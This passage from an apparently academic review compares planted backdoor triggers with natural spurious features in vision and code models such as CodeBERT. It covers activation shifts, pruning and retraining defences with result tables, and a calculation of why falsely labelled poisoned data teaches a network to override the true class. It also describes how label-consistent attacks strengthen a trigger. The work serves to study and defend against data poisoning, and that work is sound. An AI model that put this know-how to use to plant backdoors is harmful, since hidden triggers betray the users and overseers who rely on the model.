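Chen and colleagues compared how far planted and natural triggers shifted CodeBERT's activations in each of its 12 layers. In the first layer, the average shift was 0.34 for planted triggers and 0.97 for natural ones. Most of the shift from planted triggers appeared between layers 7 and 8, where it jumped from 1.08 to 6.66, and it reached 7.82 by the last layer. The shift from natural triggers grew gradually to 2.82, and samples containing them stayed mixed with clean ones.

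This suggests that poisoned training builds a response in the later layers that ordinary training does not. But the planted triggers also worked much more often, and a trigger that changes more predictions will usually change the last layers' activations more. The comparison doesn't show how many neurons carried either response. Evidence on that is divided even for planted triggers. Some depend on a few neurons, while others share many neurons with ordinary features. Le and colleagues' mixed neurons suggest that ordinary spurious features are at least as entangled as planted triggers.

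**Effect of removal.** Removing the trigger direction from vision transformers disabled most of the Trojans with little loss of clean accuracy, although some networks could then barely recognise the target class. Removing an ordinary shortcut usually lowers accuracy more or is less effective. When Le and colleagues retrained the last layer on balanced data, overall accuracy on skin lesions fell from 85% to 79%. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), however, identified graffiti as a shortcut to "freight car" in an ImageNet transformer and reduced reliance on such features with little loss of accuracy, perhaps because a freight car has many other recognisable parts.

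Natural backdoors resist defences designed for planted ones. *Fine-Pruning* deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images, but had hardly any effect on natural patches. One likely reason is that these triggers rely on neurons the network also needs for ordinary images. However, Tao and colleagues searched for new triggers after the pruning, which is a harder test for the defence than checking whether an old trigger still works.

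Retraining on natural triggers with correct labels was more effective:

| Success of natural trigger | Before | After retraining on patches | After retraining on style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Patch that changes and moves | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Half of another picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Sunrise style | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |

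Retraining with patches lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%, and retraining with style changes lowered it to 92.0%. Each kind of retraining worked best against triggers similar to those it used, so the network probably had several separate weaknesses. No retraining stopped the network from classifying half an aeroplane as an aeroplane.

Chen and colleagues got even lower success rates by training code models to ignore the natural triggers they had found. In defect detection, the average success rate fell from 37.7% to 1.9% in CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 1.2% in UniXcoder, and accuracy did not drop. But they tested only those triggers, so other natural triggers may still have worked.

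### What training rewards

The training data explains why planted triggers are stronger than ordinary spurious features. In a photograph of a cow on grass, the cow and the grass both support the label "cow". The network can lower its loss by relying on either, and nothing in the photograph indicates which should take priority when they conflict. In a poisoned photograph of a cat with a sticker and the label "truck", the cat and the sticker support different labels, and training rewards the network for relying on the sticker.

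The size of this reward is easy to calculate for two classes. Let $L$ be the lead that the class-defining features give the true class, and let $s$ be what the spurious feature or trigger adds to the labelled class's lead. Training increases the weight of that feature in proportion to one minus the probability of the labelled class:

$$\text{ordinary image: } \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s+L}} \qquad\qquad \text{falsely labelled image: } \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s-L}}$$

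In the ordinary image, $s$ and $L$ support the same label, so they add up. In the poisoned one, they oppose each other. With a lead of 5, as in the cat example, the push on the feature's weight is:

| Contribution so far ($s$) | Push, ordinary image | Push, falsely labelled image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 9 | less than 0.000001 | 0.018 |

Once the network recognises cows well, training barely strengthens its response to grass. The push on the trigger, by contrast, is still 0.5 when the trigger has cancelled the cat's lead, and it becomes small only when the target class is well ahead, so training teaches the network to override the true class. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) similarly explains that a poisoned image looks almost the same as a clean one with a different label, so the network has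 to fit the trigger heavily to tell them apart.

The calculation holds the other features fixed, whereas a real network learns them all at once. At the start of training, $L$ is close to 0 and the push is 0.5 in both cases. An ordinary cue that is easy to learn can grow strong at this stage, and it can keep $L$ small by lowering the loss. This is simplicity bias, and it can lead a network to rely entirely on an ordinary shortcut, as happened with the digits and the photographs of cars and trucks.

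Waterbirds shows what happens between these extremes. Le and colleagues varied the share of training images in which the background contradicted the bird, then tested the same birds on both backgrounds:

| Contradictory images in training | Landbirds, on land | Landbirds, on water | Waterbirds, on water | Waterbirds, on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
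| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

When the bird and the background conflicted in half the training images, the network learned to ignore the background. As these images became rarer, the background determined the prediction more often. But even with no such images in training, the network recognised 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. The training data had never shown which feature to follow when the two conflicted, and the result varied from picture to picture. In every falsely labelled poisoned image, by contrast, the object and the trigger conflict, and the label matches the trigger.

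Poisoned images with correct labels lie between these cases. As with grass and cows, the trigger and the picture's content support the same label, and *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the trigger as competing with the target class's own features during training. Yang and colleagues' experiment is another example, but their measure is much less demanding than attack success. They count test images on which the pattern raises the target class's probability by more than one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes. In the cat example, adding 3 to the truck logit would pass this test, although changing the answer takes more than 5.

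An attacker can strengthen the trigger by making the picture's own features harder to use, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* did. This makes $L$ small or even negative in the formula for ordinary images. If $L$ is −2, the push on the trigger starts at 0.88 and falls to 0.12 by the time the trigger contributes 4. With the same contribution, the push for a falsely labelled image with a lead of 5 is 0.73. A contribution of 4 would not be enough to make the network classify a clear picture of a cat as a truck.

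The attacks in the MIT study followed this order when 5% of the training images were poisoned: false labels had the highest success rates, then correct labels on altered images, then correct labels on unaltered ones. The comparison is rough because the triggers varied, but the differences in success rate are large. They also explain why a trigger with correct labels can be easy for a network to learn and still fail on most images, because the network has learned to treat the trigger as evidence for the target class but not to let it outweigh the evidence for other classes.
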